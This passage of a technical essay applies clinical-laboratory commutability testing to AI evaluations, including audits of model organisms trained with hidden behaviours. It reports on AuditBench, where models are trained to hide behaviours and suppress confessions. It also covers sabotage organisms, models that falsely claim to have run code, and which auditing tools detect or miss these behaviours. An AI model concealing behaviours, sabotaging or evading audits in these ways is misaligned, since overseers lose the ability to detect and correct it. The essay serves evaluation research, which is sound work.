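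The prediction interval is still useful in proficiency testing, where the organiser mainly needs an item that behaves like some plausible frontier system. Even a real frontier system could fail the IFCC's test, since two of the eight in the example are 3.5 points from the average, which is more than C. That is reasonable for a calibrator, because any peculiarity in it affects every result that depends on it. Linsinger and colleagues made this distinction in their work on metals in blood, using a fixed C for calibrators and a 99% prediction interval for quality-control samples. Using the prediction interval this way is safe only if both procedures are known to be reasonably precise.

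A study that starts with a fixed limit can also end up with one that depends on measurement noise. *Impact of the manufacturing process on the commutability of erythropoietin control materials* (Toll, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) tested materials for a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, with a planned limit of 20%. The team's simulation indicated that 80 patient samples in triplicate and 40 repeats of each material would give about an 80% chance of correctly passing a material that was 10% off. But the measurements varied so much that the team replaced the limit with the range that held the middle 95% of the patient samples' gaps. They acknowledge that the result is not a rigorous demonstration of commutability.

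### Testing by recalibration

If the reference material is meant to be a calibrator, a laboratory can also test its commutability by recalibrating every procedure with it and checking whether the procedures then agree on patient samples. Budd, Weykamp and colleagues (2018) call this calibration effectiveness in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 3*. In their example, seven procedures measured 40 samples, and the largest acceptable spread between the highest and lowest median bias (C) was 6%. The spread was 76.6% before recalibration and 21.6% afterwards. Nearly all of the remaining spread came from one procedure, whose results were still 21.3% low. Without it, the spread was 1.5%, so the material was commutable for the other procedures on this measure. However, the median concealed a problem with one of those procedures, whose bias changed at the highest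 concentrations. Budd and colleagues attribute this to a poorly fitting calibration curve. AI evaluators could run a similar test by shifting their scores until they agree on the reference model and then comparing their scores for frontier systems.

### Too few frontier systems

To meet the minimum requirement in the worked example, U must be below 1.5 points, so u must be below 0.75. Adding frontier systems alone cannot achieve this, because the reference model's standard error of 0.8 already exceeds that limit. If extra repeats reduce the standard error to 0.5, the panel's contribution, s²/n, can be at most 0.75² − 0.5², or about 0.31. Since s² is 6, the panel needs 20 systems. A panel of that size would justify the coverage factor of 1.9, which lowers the number of systems needed to 17.

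More repeats on each frontier system would also help if much of the scatter came from random error. If random error made up half of the variance of 6, tripling the repeats would reduce the variance to 4 and the required panel to 13 systems. If nearly all the scatter came from d, the extra repeats would barely reduce it.

The calculation assumes the systems are independent, which is doubtful when several come from one developer. Systems with similar training data and tool use are likely to have similar values of d. If a panel of n systems contains m from each developer and their gaps have a correlation of ρ within a developer, the panel is equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent systems. Eight systems in four pairs with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 8/1.5, or about 5.3. This raises U from 2.4 to 2.7, and model 3 only just passes.

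Adding more models from the same developers soon stops helping. If the correlation between models from the same developer is 0.5, four developers can supply the equivalent of at most eight independent systems, however many models they release. Reaching the equivalent of 20 independent systems would take ten developers. Nobody has measured this correlation for a pair of AI evaluation procedures, but the differences between model families that Zheng and Yang found on ordinary benchmarks suggest that it is above zero.

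Evaluators could avoid part of the problem by limiting the verdict to the eight systems. If those eight are the whole frontier, they are no longer a sample, so the differences between them add no uncertainty to the average and only random error remains. However, evaluators usually want a reference model so that they can trust their results on the next system, whose gap could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 13.6 points. If they limit the verdict, they therefore have to repeat the check whenever a new system appears.

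### Choosing C

C should come from the decision that depends on the scores. Suppose, as before, that a developer has promised extra safeguards for any system that can solve more than half of the tasks, and that every system scoring within 8 points of that threshold gets a closer examination. An error of up to 8 points then does little harm, because a system on the wrong side of the threshold would still be examined more closely.

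Noncommutability can be allowed only part of those 8 points, because the choice of tasks and random error also contribute to the deviation. Linsinger and colleagues allowed it three eighths of the tolerated deviation, which gives 3 points here. This keeps noncommutability a minor source of error. The squares of independent errors add, so an error three eighths as large as all the others combined increases the total by only about 7%.

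Greg Miller, who led the IFCC's work on commutability, said on a podcast of the journal *Clinical Chemistry* that the criterion for a calibrator must account for the risk of harm to patients from decisions based on uncertain results. For AI systems, the harm is probably lopsided, because clearing a dangerous system is usually worse than imposing safeguards on a harmless one. The IFCC's method uses the same limit in both directions, but evaluators could set unequal limits, for example by tolerating 4 points of error towards caution and only 2 towards clearance.

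A value of C that suits the decision may still be impossible to verify. *Recommendations for Setting a Criterion for Assessing Commutability of Secondary Calibrator Certified Reference Materials* (Miller, Keller and colleagues, 2023) therefore advises estimating how many measurements verifying a proposed value would require.

Linsinger and colleagues had this difficulty with metals in blood. They sent 42 patient samples and six samples of each of their three reference materials to the laboratories, which measured each sample three times. Most verdicts were inconclusive, and for most metals the main problem was too few samples of the reference materials. The team calculated that 30 to 36 patient samples would have been enough for every metal except lead, but that it would have needed about 20 samples of each reference material.

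For lead, the required sample numbers were far larger. One material needed 135 reference samples and 164 patient samples. The calculation for another gave about 82,000 reference samples and 78 patient samples, but the 82,000 is probably an artefact of the spreadsheet tool that searched for the smallest total. A few more patient samples would have cut that number drastically, unless the reference samples' results were about a thousand times as scattered as the patients'. The first material's requirement is enough to show that C was impractical.

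The team then raised the limit C to a value its data could confirm and calculated how much this would add to the total uncertainty of a patient's result. The increase was small to moderate, so the team judged the materials suitable for calibration. Because a limit chosen this way guarantees a pass, the evidence that the materials are suitable comes from the uncertainty calculation. A laboratory can use that calculation to check whether the larger uncertainty is acceptable for its own decisions.

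AI evaluators with eight systems could do the same. If the reference model's standard error is 0.5, U is 2 points and the smallest C that meets the minimum requirement is 4. If the systems come in four correlated pairs, the smallest C is about 4.7. Rounding up to 5 and applying the three-eighths rule in reverse gives a tolerated error of about 13 points. The developer would then have to examine more closely every system that scores between 37% and 63%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the extra examination costs and how many systems fall in that range.

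### Scores near 0% or 100%

The test assumes that the gaps vary by about the same amount at every level. Blood tests often violate this assumption because their errors grow with the amount of the measurand. Nilsson and colleagues recommend working with logarithms in that case, and they also allow other transformations. A percentage score needs one that stretches both ends of the scale, because scores have less room to differ near 0% and 100%.

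The usual scale is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks solved. Suppose that B's larger compute budget raises a typical frontier system by 12 points, from 50% to 62%, and raises a reference model trained intensively on the tasks by 1.5 points, from 96% to 97.5%. In percentage points, d_RM is −10.5 and the reference model looks badly noncommutable, but in log-odds both gaps are 0.49 and d_RM is zero. C must also be converted to log-odds, and near a threshold of 50%, 3 points correspond to 0.12.

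A score of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds. Evaluators can add half a task to both the solved and the unsolved counts to make the value finite, but no formula can recover the missing information. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.2 at a score of 50% and 0.64 at 97.5%. A reference model that solves nearly every task is therefore likely to produce an inconclusive verdict, and using harder tasks would help more than transforming the scores.

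### Yes/no findings

Some evaluations end in a finding such as "hidden behaviour detected" instead of a score. A single yes from one evaluator and a single no from another are not enough to calculate an average gap or standard error. Evaluators can repeat the audit and compare detection rates, but this takes many runs. If A detects the behaviour in 18 of 20 audits of the reference model and B in 10 of 20, the gap is 40 percentage points with a standard error of 13. Even if the panel added no uncertainty, U would be about 26 points. Reducing U to 10 points would take about 136 audits by each evaluator.

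The audits also have to be independent. People who have found the behaviour once know where to look the next time, so each repeat needs a new team or an automated auditor with no memory of earlier runs. Evaluators could save some of this effort by recording a graded result, such as how strongly the auditor suspects a hidden behaviour or how many hours it took to find one, and applying the ordinary test to those numbers.

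The panel of frontier systems is a harder problem. If both evaluators report no hidden behaviour in any of them, the average difference between their results is zero, but nobody can tell whether the behaviour is absent or both audits missed it. A reference model that has the behaviour would then have no comparable systems in the panel, and the IFCC's method does not allow extrapolating to it.

Evaluators could choose a behaviour that frontier systems are known to show to different degrees, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. They could then build a reference model with that behaviour and compare it with the panel in the usual way. A pass would apply only to that behaviour.

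## How a reference model's training and architecture change what evaluators find

Processing blood for storage may change how an instrument reads it, and reference models have a similar weakness. A frontier system that flatters or misleads its users presumably learned to do so during long and varied training, while a reference model learns it from a few thousand texts produced for the purpose. Those texts can leave other traces in the model, and an evaluator may detect the traces instead of the behaviour. The evaluator could then miss the behaviour in a frontier system without them.

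### How makers build in a behaviour

A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour. They usually make one by fine-tuning a finished chat model, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of texts. The texts can be demonstrations, which are conversations where the assistant shows the behaviour, and the model learns to imitate them. They can also be documents, such as invented research reports about a fictional AI that has the behaviour. The researchers then tell the model that it is this AI, and it behaves as the documents describe.

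In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used both methods to build 56 models for comparing auditing tools. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and had it play PRISM-4, the product of a fictional company called Nexus Research. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, the demonstration set had 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The document set had 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed the behaviour.

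Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked. A blog post by Sheshadri and colleagues reports confession rates of about 51% for document-trained models and 9% for demonstration-trained ones. A system competently hiding something would not confess, so the team trained the models further against it. An automated interrogator extracted confessions, and another language model rewrote the replies without the admissions. Supervised fine-tuning, the weaker version of this training, only teaches the model to imitate the cleaned replies. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), the stronger version, also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. According to the post, KTO cut the confession rates to about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for demonstration-trained ones.

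Crossing the two ways of building in a behaviour with the two kinds of training against confession gives four groups of 14 models.

The KTO training also introduced an accidental fault. About 11% of the original training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, and models trained on them sometimes finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message. The team found this in a fifth of the 11,060 transcripts it scanned, and almost all of the affected transcripts came from KTO models. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. Before the correction, an evaluator could have used this fault alone to tell a KTO model from an ordinary one, without learning anything about the model's hidden behaviour.

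### Marks that narrow training leaves

Other marks come from the training method itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms built on seven models. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They then averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens (words or pieces of words).

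The web texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but when the team translated the average difference into words, 20 to 80% of the top 20 words at the most revealing position concerned the fine-tuning subject. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, these included words such as "culinary". When the team added the difference back to a model's activations as it wrote, its output was much like its fine-tuning data.

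Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an auditing agent, a language model that independently investigates another model. After five exchanges with the target, the agent named the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the clues did so for 39%, even after 50 exchanges.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text concerns cakes, a model can reduce its errors by always leaning towards cakes. Mixing in unrelated web text weakened the traces, and when the two kinds of text were mixed equally, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. However, the mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, most noticeably the smallest Llama model.

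Fine-tuning also leaves traces in a model's weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the changes behind a fine-tuned behaviour are concentrated in a few directions, so someone with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can isolate the behaviour.

Some models even repeat material from their training texts. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note on the forum LessWrong, reports on smaller document-trained AuditBench models built on Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B. Without any instruction to play PRISM-4, these models mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. The team checked 300 of the completions with such mentions and judged that in 41% the mention had no connection to the prompt. About half of those also described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. Multiplying the three figures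 gives about 3%, so an evaluator who collected 100 completions on miscellaneous subjects could expect about three to reveal the hidden behaviour.

### Two procedures on four kinds of model

AuditBench uses an investigator agent, run by the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5, to compare evaluation procedures. By default the agent can only chat with the target and set its system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent makes ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if another model judges at least one correct. The team ran each of 13 agents (the default and 12 versions with an extra tool) 16 times on each of the 56 models, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

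The most successful tool was scaffolded text completion. A helper model writes 20 or 100 openings, and the target continues each one as plain text, outside the chat format. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with this tool, compared with 35.5% for the default agent. Without the helper, agents that had to write the openings themselves did no better than the default agent, and in two thirds of those runs they never used the tool.

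But the advantage depends on how the model was trained. On document-trained models, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after KTO. The four groups have equal numbers of models, so its overall success rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on demonstration-trained models. The default agent's average on those models cannot have been much lower. It succeeded in about 34% of runs on those with the weaker training against confession, and no tool beat it by more than 2.1 points on those with KTO.

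This is enough for a rough commutability test of one group of models against another. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the default agent succeeded in 40.2% of runs, so the gap between the two procedures was 46.4 points. On demonstration-trained models with KTO, the gap was at most 2.1 points. If the demonstration-trained models served as the panel and the document-trained models as the reference models, the difference in bias, d_RM, would be at least 44 points.

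The 16 runs on one model are not independent evidence, so the margin of error should be based on the 14 behaviours. If we pessimistically assume that the gap varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 40 points, each group's average gap has a standard error of 10.7 points and d_RM has one of about 15. With a coverage factor of 2, the interval still starts at 14 points, so the verdict is noncommutable for any limit below 14 points. Changing to log-odds makes no difference, because the gaps are then about 2.3 and 0.1.

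AuditBench models are therefore not commutable even with one another. A single frontier population has only one average gap between these two procedures, so at most one of the two groups can match it closely, and the data don't indicate which.

Plain text completion probably explains part of this, because it returns a model to the format of the documents. The leaks that Arcadia Alignment counted would also help explain it, if the Llama models leak as the Qwen models do. The mixture of training texts may matter too. Half of the demonstration set was ordinary conversations, which is close to the proportion of unrelated text that hid the marks from Minder and colleagues' agents. That study, however, mixed in web text and tested smaller models.

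Training on demonstrations also leaves traces that a suitable tool can detect. The default agent rarely discovered the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. Another scaffolded tool makes the target write the user's side of the conversation, and this model tended to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as such users itself. It identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on the demonstration-trained version and 15 of 16 on the document-trained one, both with the weaker training against confession. A frontier system might well favour its developer's staff without having been trained on thousands of conversations with them, in which case it would be less likely to invent such users.

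How two procedures compare also depends on the behaviour. One tool gives the agent summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor that tries out risky scenarios. With these summaries, the agent identified the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 by default. For the model that withholds information to protect animals, the number of correct identifications fell from 60 to 37. Agents often pursued leads from the summaries, such as self-preservation, and explored less on their own.

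### White-box tools against black-box tools

A black-box tool uses only the text that goes into a model and comes out of it. A white-box tool also reads or changes what happens inside. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools:

- Sparse autoencoders split activations into features that people can label, such as "AI governance".
- The logit lens shows which words a model is leaning towards partway through its computation.
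- Activation oracles are language models that describe another model's activations in words.
- Two kinds of steering vector push the activations in a chosen direction, one towards honesty and the other towards the state of a model that has begun to confess.

None of them matched the scaffolded black-box tools, even on the models where they worked best. Whether they helped depended on the group. The table shows the five tools' average effect on the agent's success rate, compared with the default.

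| Behaviour built in with | Training against confession | Average change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 point either way |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points |

An evaluator who studied only the first group would add white-box tools to the audit, while one who studied only the last would leave them out. The averages hide large differences between tools. Honesty steering, for example, lowered the success rate everywhere, to 22.3% overall. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

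Tools can greatly improve detection on individual models. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On the document-trained version with the weaker training against confession, the default agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders it succeeded in 8, with activation oracles in 14, and with scaffolded text completion in 15. The autoencoders had found features about AI governance in the model's response to generic prompts, which resemble the marks that Minder and colleagues describe. A developer's own system might be hostile to regulation without showing such features in unrelated conversations.

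Some of the drop with KTO may also come from the tools' settings. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the strength of the steering vectors and the filters for the autoencoders using 12 of the models, all of which had the weaker training against confession, and these settings may not suit the KTO models. The loss still counts in a commutability study, because the settings are part of the procedure, but the table probably overstates how much KTO itself hides from a white-box tool.

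### Other model families and architectures

Four training combinations on a single Llama model cannot show whether the tools would rank the same on a model of another size or family. AuditBench includes versions of its models built on Qwen 3 14B, which is a fifth of the size and from a different developer, and these would suit such a test. But its appendix on them covers only how strongly they show their behaviours and how often they confess, with no audits, so the question is open. In a reply to Arcadia Alignment, one of AuditBench's makers wrote that the team had not used the Qwen models for much.

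Anyone repeating the comparison on the Qwen versions should first check how clearly each one shows its behaviour, because a tool may fail on a model that barely shows it simply because there was little to find. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened the versions for this using criteria set in advance, and tested their method on seven.

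There is direct evidence that white-box results from one model may not hold for another. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares model organisms trained by different methods to show the same behaviour equally strongly. Activation oracles did much better on some than on others. The training method that made models easiest to interpret also varied with the behaviour, the tool and the model architecture. The one partial exception was the method the paper calls "integrated", which often produced models that were harder to interpret than the rest.

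A white-box tool can also change when the model does. Sheshadri and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that another company had trained for Llama 3.3 70B, and read their features from layer 50. They computed steering vectors separately for each target. To apply these methods to a frontier system, an evaluator would have to train new autoencoders, pick new layers and set new thresholds. The evaluator would then have tested one procedure on the reference model and used a largely different one on the frontier system. A laboratory would have the same difficulty if its reagents worked on the reference material but not on blood.

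Minder and colleagues found readable marks in all three model families they examined, which suggests that the marks are fairly general. Mixing unrelated text into the training text removed the marks less consistently. One part unrelated text to ten parts training text was enough for a small Llama model, while a small Qwen model still showed some relevant words at two parts unrelated text to one part training text.

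Those models and AuditBench's are all dense, so every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, which is the design of many of the largest open-weight models, a routing step sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads one property from activations, can still be used between layers, at points where the sub-networks' outputs are combined. But evaluators have to retrain it on the new model's activations, and its accuracy on a dense reference model is no evidence that the retrained probe will be as accurate. Tools that look for changes in the weights are also harder to apply, because a behaviour may be spread over sub-networks that handle different tokens.

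Kane and colleagues got a result on a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using a tool that does not read activations. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a small share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form picks it up more readily than one that does not. Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. Updating 5% of the weights gave a score for this behaviour that was 64% of the score from updating all of them. For two behaviours the model was not known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

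### What a good reference model needs

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) proposes three requirements for a model that deliberately withholds answers. The model should be selective, withholding only what its overseer would also miss. It should be robust, so that it keeps withholding when evaluators try to elicit the answer. And it should retain the knowledge, since otherwise there is nothing for evaluators to elicit.

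They argue that success on a model whose secret is easy to extract reflects the model's weakness, so it gives little evidence about whether the method would work on more capable models. Failure on a model that has lost the knowledge is equally uninformative. Both cases are also bad for a commutability test. If every procedure succeeds on the reference model, or every procedure fails, the gap between any two of them is close to zero, however much their results differ on frontier systems.

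The rest of the model has to stay normal too. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) recommend that makers of model organisms check that the behaviour is present, that general abilities have survived, and that the model's reasoning and activations still look natural. They used several methods to build models with demographic biases in clinical reasoning, then had an agent audit them. The agent's success in finding the biases correlated with the results of these checks.

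How badly current organisms do on the last two counts is disputed. Arcadia Alignment found that most of the organisms it tested had much less coherent preferences than the models they came from, and that many followed instructions less well. One AuditBench model built on Qwen used its reasoning section correctly in only 56% of cases, down from 100%. One of AuditBench's makers replied that the team had trained these models without reasoning and in a new chat format, which probably explains that failure. Another commenter thought that most of the evidence was weak, except perhaps the drop in coherence, and that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to do worse on tests of precise instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues' own check suggests the problem is milder, since three retrained KTO models kept 95.4% of the original Llama's performance on instruction-following tests.

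The leaks are harder to dismiss, since the same commenter accepted that the hidden behaviours are too conspicuous in models meant for testing auditors, but saw no problem for some other kinds of research. Arcadia Alignment makes a related distinction between severity, or how strongly a model shows the behaviour, and realism. Severe cases are useful for testing whether a safeguard holds up under pressure, but realism matters more for calibrating evaluators.

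### Can varied construction bracket the frontier?

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which training combination comes closest to a future frontier system, so they test tools on many kinds of model. If a result holds for all of them, it doesn't depend on guessing the right kind. If it varies, the range shows how much the way a model is built affects the result.

This works for some comparisons. Honesty steering did worse than the default agent in every case, so an evaluator has a decent reason to avoid it. The advantage from scaffolded text completion ranged from almost nothing to 46 points, which is too wide a range for adjusting one procedure's results to another's. A cautious developer could plan for the bottom of the range and assume that no tool improves much on plain conversation.

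But frontier systems may lie outside the range these models cover. All 56 models share a base model, a fictional identity, a fine-tuning method and the language models that wrote their training texts. Varying the last steps of construction does not reveal the effects of what they share. The hardest group, on which the tools averaged 22.2%, may still be easier to audit than a system whose behaviour arose throughout its training. Sheshadri and colleagues name narrow fine-tuning as a limitation for this reason. Differences in capability and in the ability to recognise a test could widen the gap further.

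AuditBench cannot settle this, because it has reference models but no panel of frontier systems with known hidden behaviours to compare them with. It also provides little evidence about false alarms, since every model has a hidden behaviour to find and the agent gets ten guesses.

Kane and colleagues come closer to comparing model organisms with natural behaviour. Ten prompting methods could not distinguish five of their own model organisms from control models without the hidden behaviour, but limited fine-tuning could. Similarly, ordinary test prompts did not reveal Qwen3.6's false claims of running code, which the team had not trained in, but fine-tuning did. The method also distinguished Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, from two models that do not. These results are encouraging, but two natural behaviours in mid-sized open-weight models are a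 very small panel, and the team did not test the method in a realistic audit.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tests the audit that Anthropic uses on its own systems before release. A person working with an automated agent examined five models, three of which the company had trained to sabotage it. The audit caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models, which provided at least a small check on false alarms. However, the saboteurs had no training in concealment, so they were easy to catch by Finke and colleagues' standard of robustness.

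## Calibrating on weaker systems and measuring stronger ones

The makers of a reference model need affordable weights that they can change, so they usually start from a model well below the frontier. Even if the resulting model's behaviour is perfectly natural, the model is weaker than the systems evaluators want to measure. Laboratories that test blood have a rule against the equivalent mistake.

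### The range rule

The amount in a reference material must fall within both the range of the patient samples and the procedure's measuring interval, the range of amounts the procedure can measure reliably. Wise and colleagues chose donors whose vitamin D ranged from 6 to 60 nanograms per millilitre, so SRM 2969 and SRM 2970, at 13.9 and 33.1, are well within the donors' range. The rule applies even to the short check of a new batch, for which *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch* calls for at least three patient samples, all with amounts close to the new batch's.

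The rule exists because a material can pass at one level and fail at another. *Different Analytical Modes on Automatic Hematology Analyzers for Testing Quality Control Materials* compares two brands of control material for blood counts on two analysers. One brand passed for white cells at its low and medium levels. At its high level, the second analyser read 16.77, outside the range of 15.70 to 16.31 predicted from patient samples. The same brand's red cell counts also passed at the two lower levels and failed at the highest. The other brand passed for white cells at all three levels, but its highest level was only 12.65 on the first analyser, compared with 15.77 for the brand that failed. Toll and colleagues allowed for such changes by analysing their hormone samples in two ranges, 1 to 20 and 7 to 120 units per litre.

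A reference model that solves 15% of the tasks breaks the rule if the panel's scores run from 60 to 90%. Its makers could bring its score into that range by training it on the tasks, but it might then solve them by reproducing memorised solutions.

The measuring interval matters too. A test has a floor effect if weak models all score near zero and a ceiling effect if strong models all score near the maximum. Even evaluators with very different methods will agree on scores at either end.

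### Two evaluators who differ only on hard tasks

Suppose a test has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Evaluators A and B get identical results on the easy tasks. On the hard tasks, B's scaffold makes the system check its work and try again, so it solves twice as many as it does for A, up to all 50.

| System | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved, A | Hard tasks solved, B | Total, A | Total, B | Gap (B − A) |
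|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Frontier system 1 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Frontier system 2 | 50 | 15 | 30 | 65 | 80 | 15 |
| Frontier system 3 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| Later system | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The evaluators agree exactly on the reference model but differ by an average of 15 points on the three frontier systems, so d_RM is −15. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any system that solves more than 75 tasks, the second and third frontier systems would need them under B's scores, but none of the three would under A's. Applied strictly, the IFCC's method would not give a verdict, because no system on the panel scores near 30. The evaluators agree again on the later system because it has reached the ceiling.

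Converting to log-odds does not help here, because the reference model's gap is zero on any scale, while the frontier systems' gaps range from 0.44 to 1.35 in log-odds.

Running the reference model more often would help only if it sometimes solved a hard task, and even then it would take many runs. If it solved 1% of hard tasks with A and 2% with B, each evaluator would need about 1,180 attempts at hard tasks before the difference was twice its standard error. For frontier system 2, which solves 30% with A and 60% with B, 20 attempts each would be enough.

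### Predicting scores beyond the known range

Benchmark prediction provides good evidence that relationships learned on weak models can break down on strong ones. To save money on testing, the evaluator runs a new model on a small part of a benchmark and estimates its full score using earlier models' complete results.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. It first splits the models at random, so that the new models resemble the earlier ones, and then uses the weakest half of the models to predict the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for three of the methods.

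| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression is fitted on the earlier models to predict a full score from results on the sample. It was the best method on models similar to these, but on stronger ones it did worse than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks. Quadrupling the number of questions barely helped, because the error came from the fitted relationship.

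AIPW also learns from earlier models, but it compares its predictions with the new model's actual answers on the sample and corrects for the average error. It was the only method that still beat the plain average on stronger models, though its advantage had nearly disappeared at 200 questions.

An evaluator who uses weak models to work out how A's scores relate to B's, and then applies the result to stronger models, is extrapolating in the same way as the regression. The gap in this experiment is large, since it skips the models between the weakest half and the strongest 30%. A new system often has a predecessor that is closer to it, but many reference models are further below the frontier than that predecessor.

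### Graders that miss stronger models' mistakes

Many evaluations use a language model to grade answers, and evaluators check the grader on answers that people have already marked. If those answers come from a weaker model than the one being evaluated, the check may overstate the grader's accuracy.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models grade one another's answers to 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 problems in other subjects, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The team compared answering models on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so the drop is not simply due to stronger models failing on harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to carry an early mistake through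 a consistent argument.

Such a drop can ruin a correction learned on the weaker model. The usual correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, is

true share correct = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader accepts and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose the grader accepts every right answer, and a strong model is right 60% of the time. With a specificity of 17%, the grader accepts 93.2% of its answers. If the evaluator corrects this with the 68% measured on the weak model, the estimate is 90%, which is still 30 points too high.

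The difference between two graders also changes with the strength of the model being graded. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in catching errors shrank as the answering models got stronger, because both graders missed more. Two evaluators using these graders could therefore disagree about a weak reference model but agree on a score for a frontier system that is too high. The example with hard tasks showed the reverse, so evaluators cannot assume that a weak model always understates the difference between graders.

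Most of the models in that study were small, but *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern in stronger ones. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded individual steps in difficult mathematical arguments, and all three most easily caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. When grading, Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the stronger models' errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures how well a model's explanations help a rater tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On all five benchmarks, the most accurate models tended to rank among the lowest on this measure, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise. The raters were also language models, so this result may not hold for human experts.

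A correction can also fail between two models of similar size. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher. When both models shared one correction, Gemma appeared 33.0 points worse with one grader and 21.8 points worse with another, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The paper also tested two methods that calibrated the grader on each model's own answers. The more robust one correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 13 to 15 points.

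Fiedler recommends measuring the sum of sensitivity and specificity separately for each model before applying the same correction to them. A large difference between models suggests that a shared correction may be wrong, but it can also be wrong when the difference is not significant. On mathematics questions, for example, the two models were practically tied and the graders' accuracy did not differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind.

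Two graders with the same overall accuracy can also make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar overall scores as graders, but their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements. If such conditions rarely come up in a reference model's answers but come up more often in a frontier system's, GPT-5.4 could agree with another grader on the reference model and be much stricter on the frontier system.

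### METR's time horizon at the end of its range

Sometimes the frontier system falls outside the measuring interval. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's tracker, lists the May 2026 value for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

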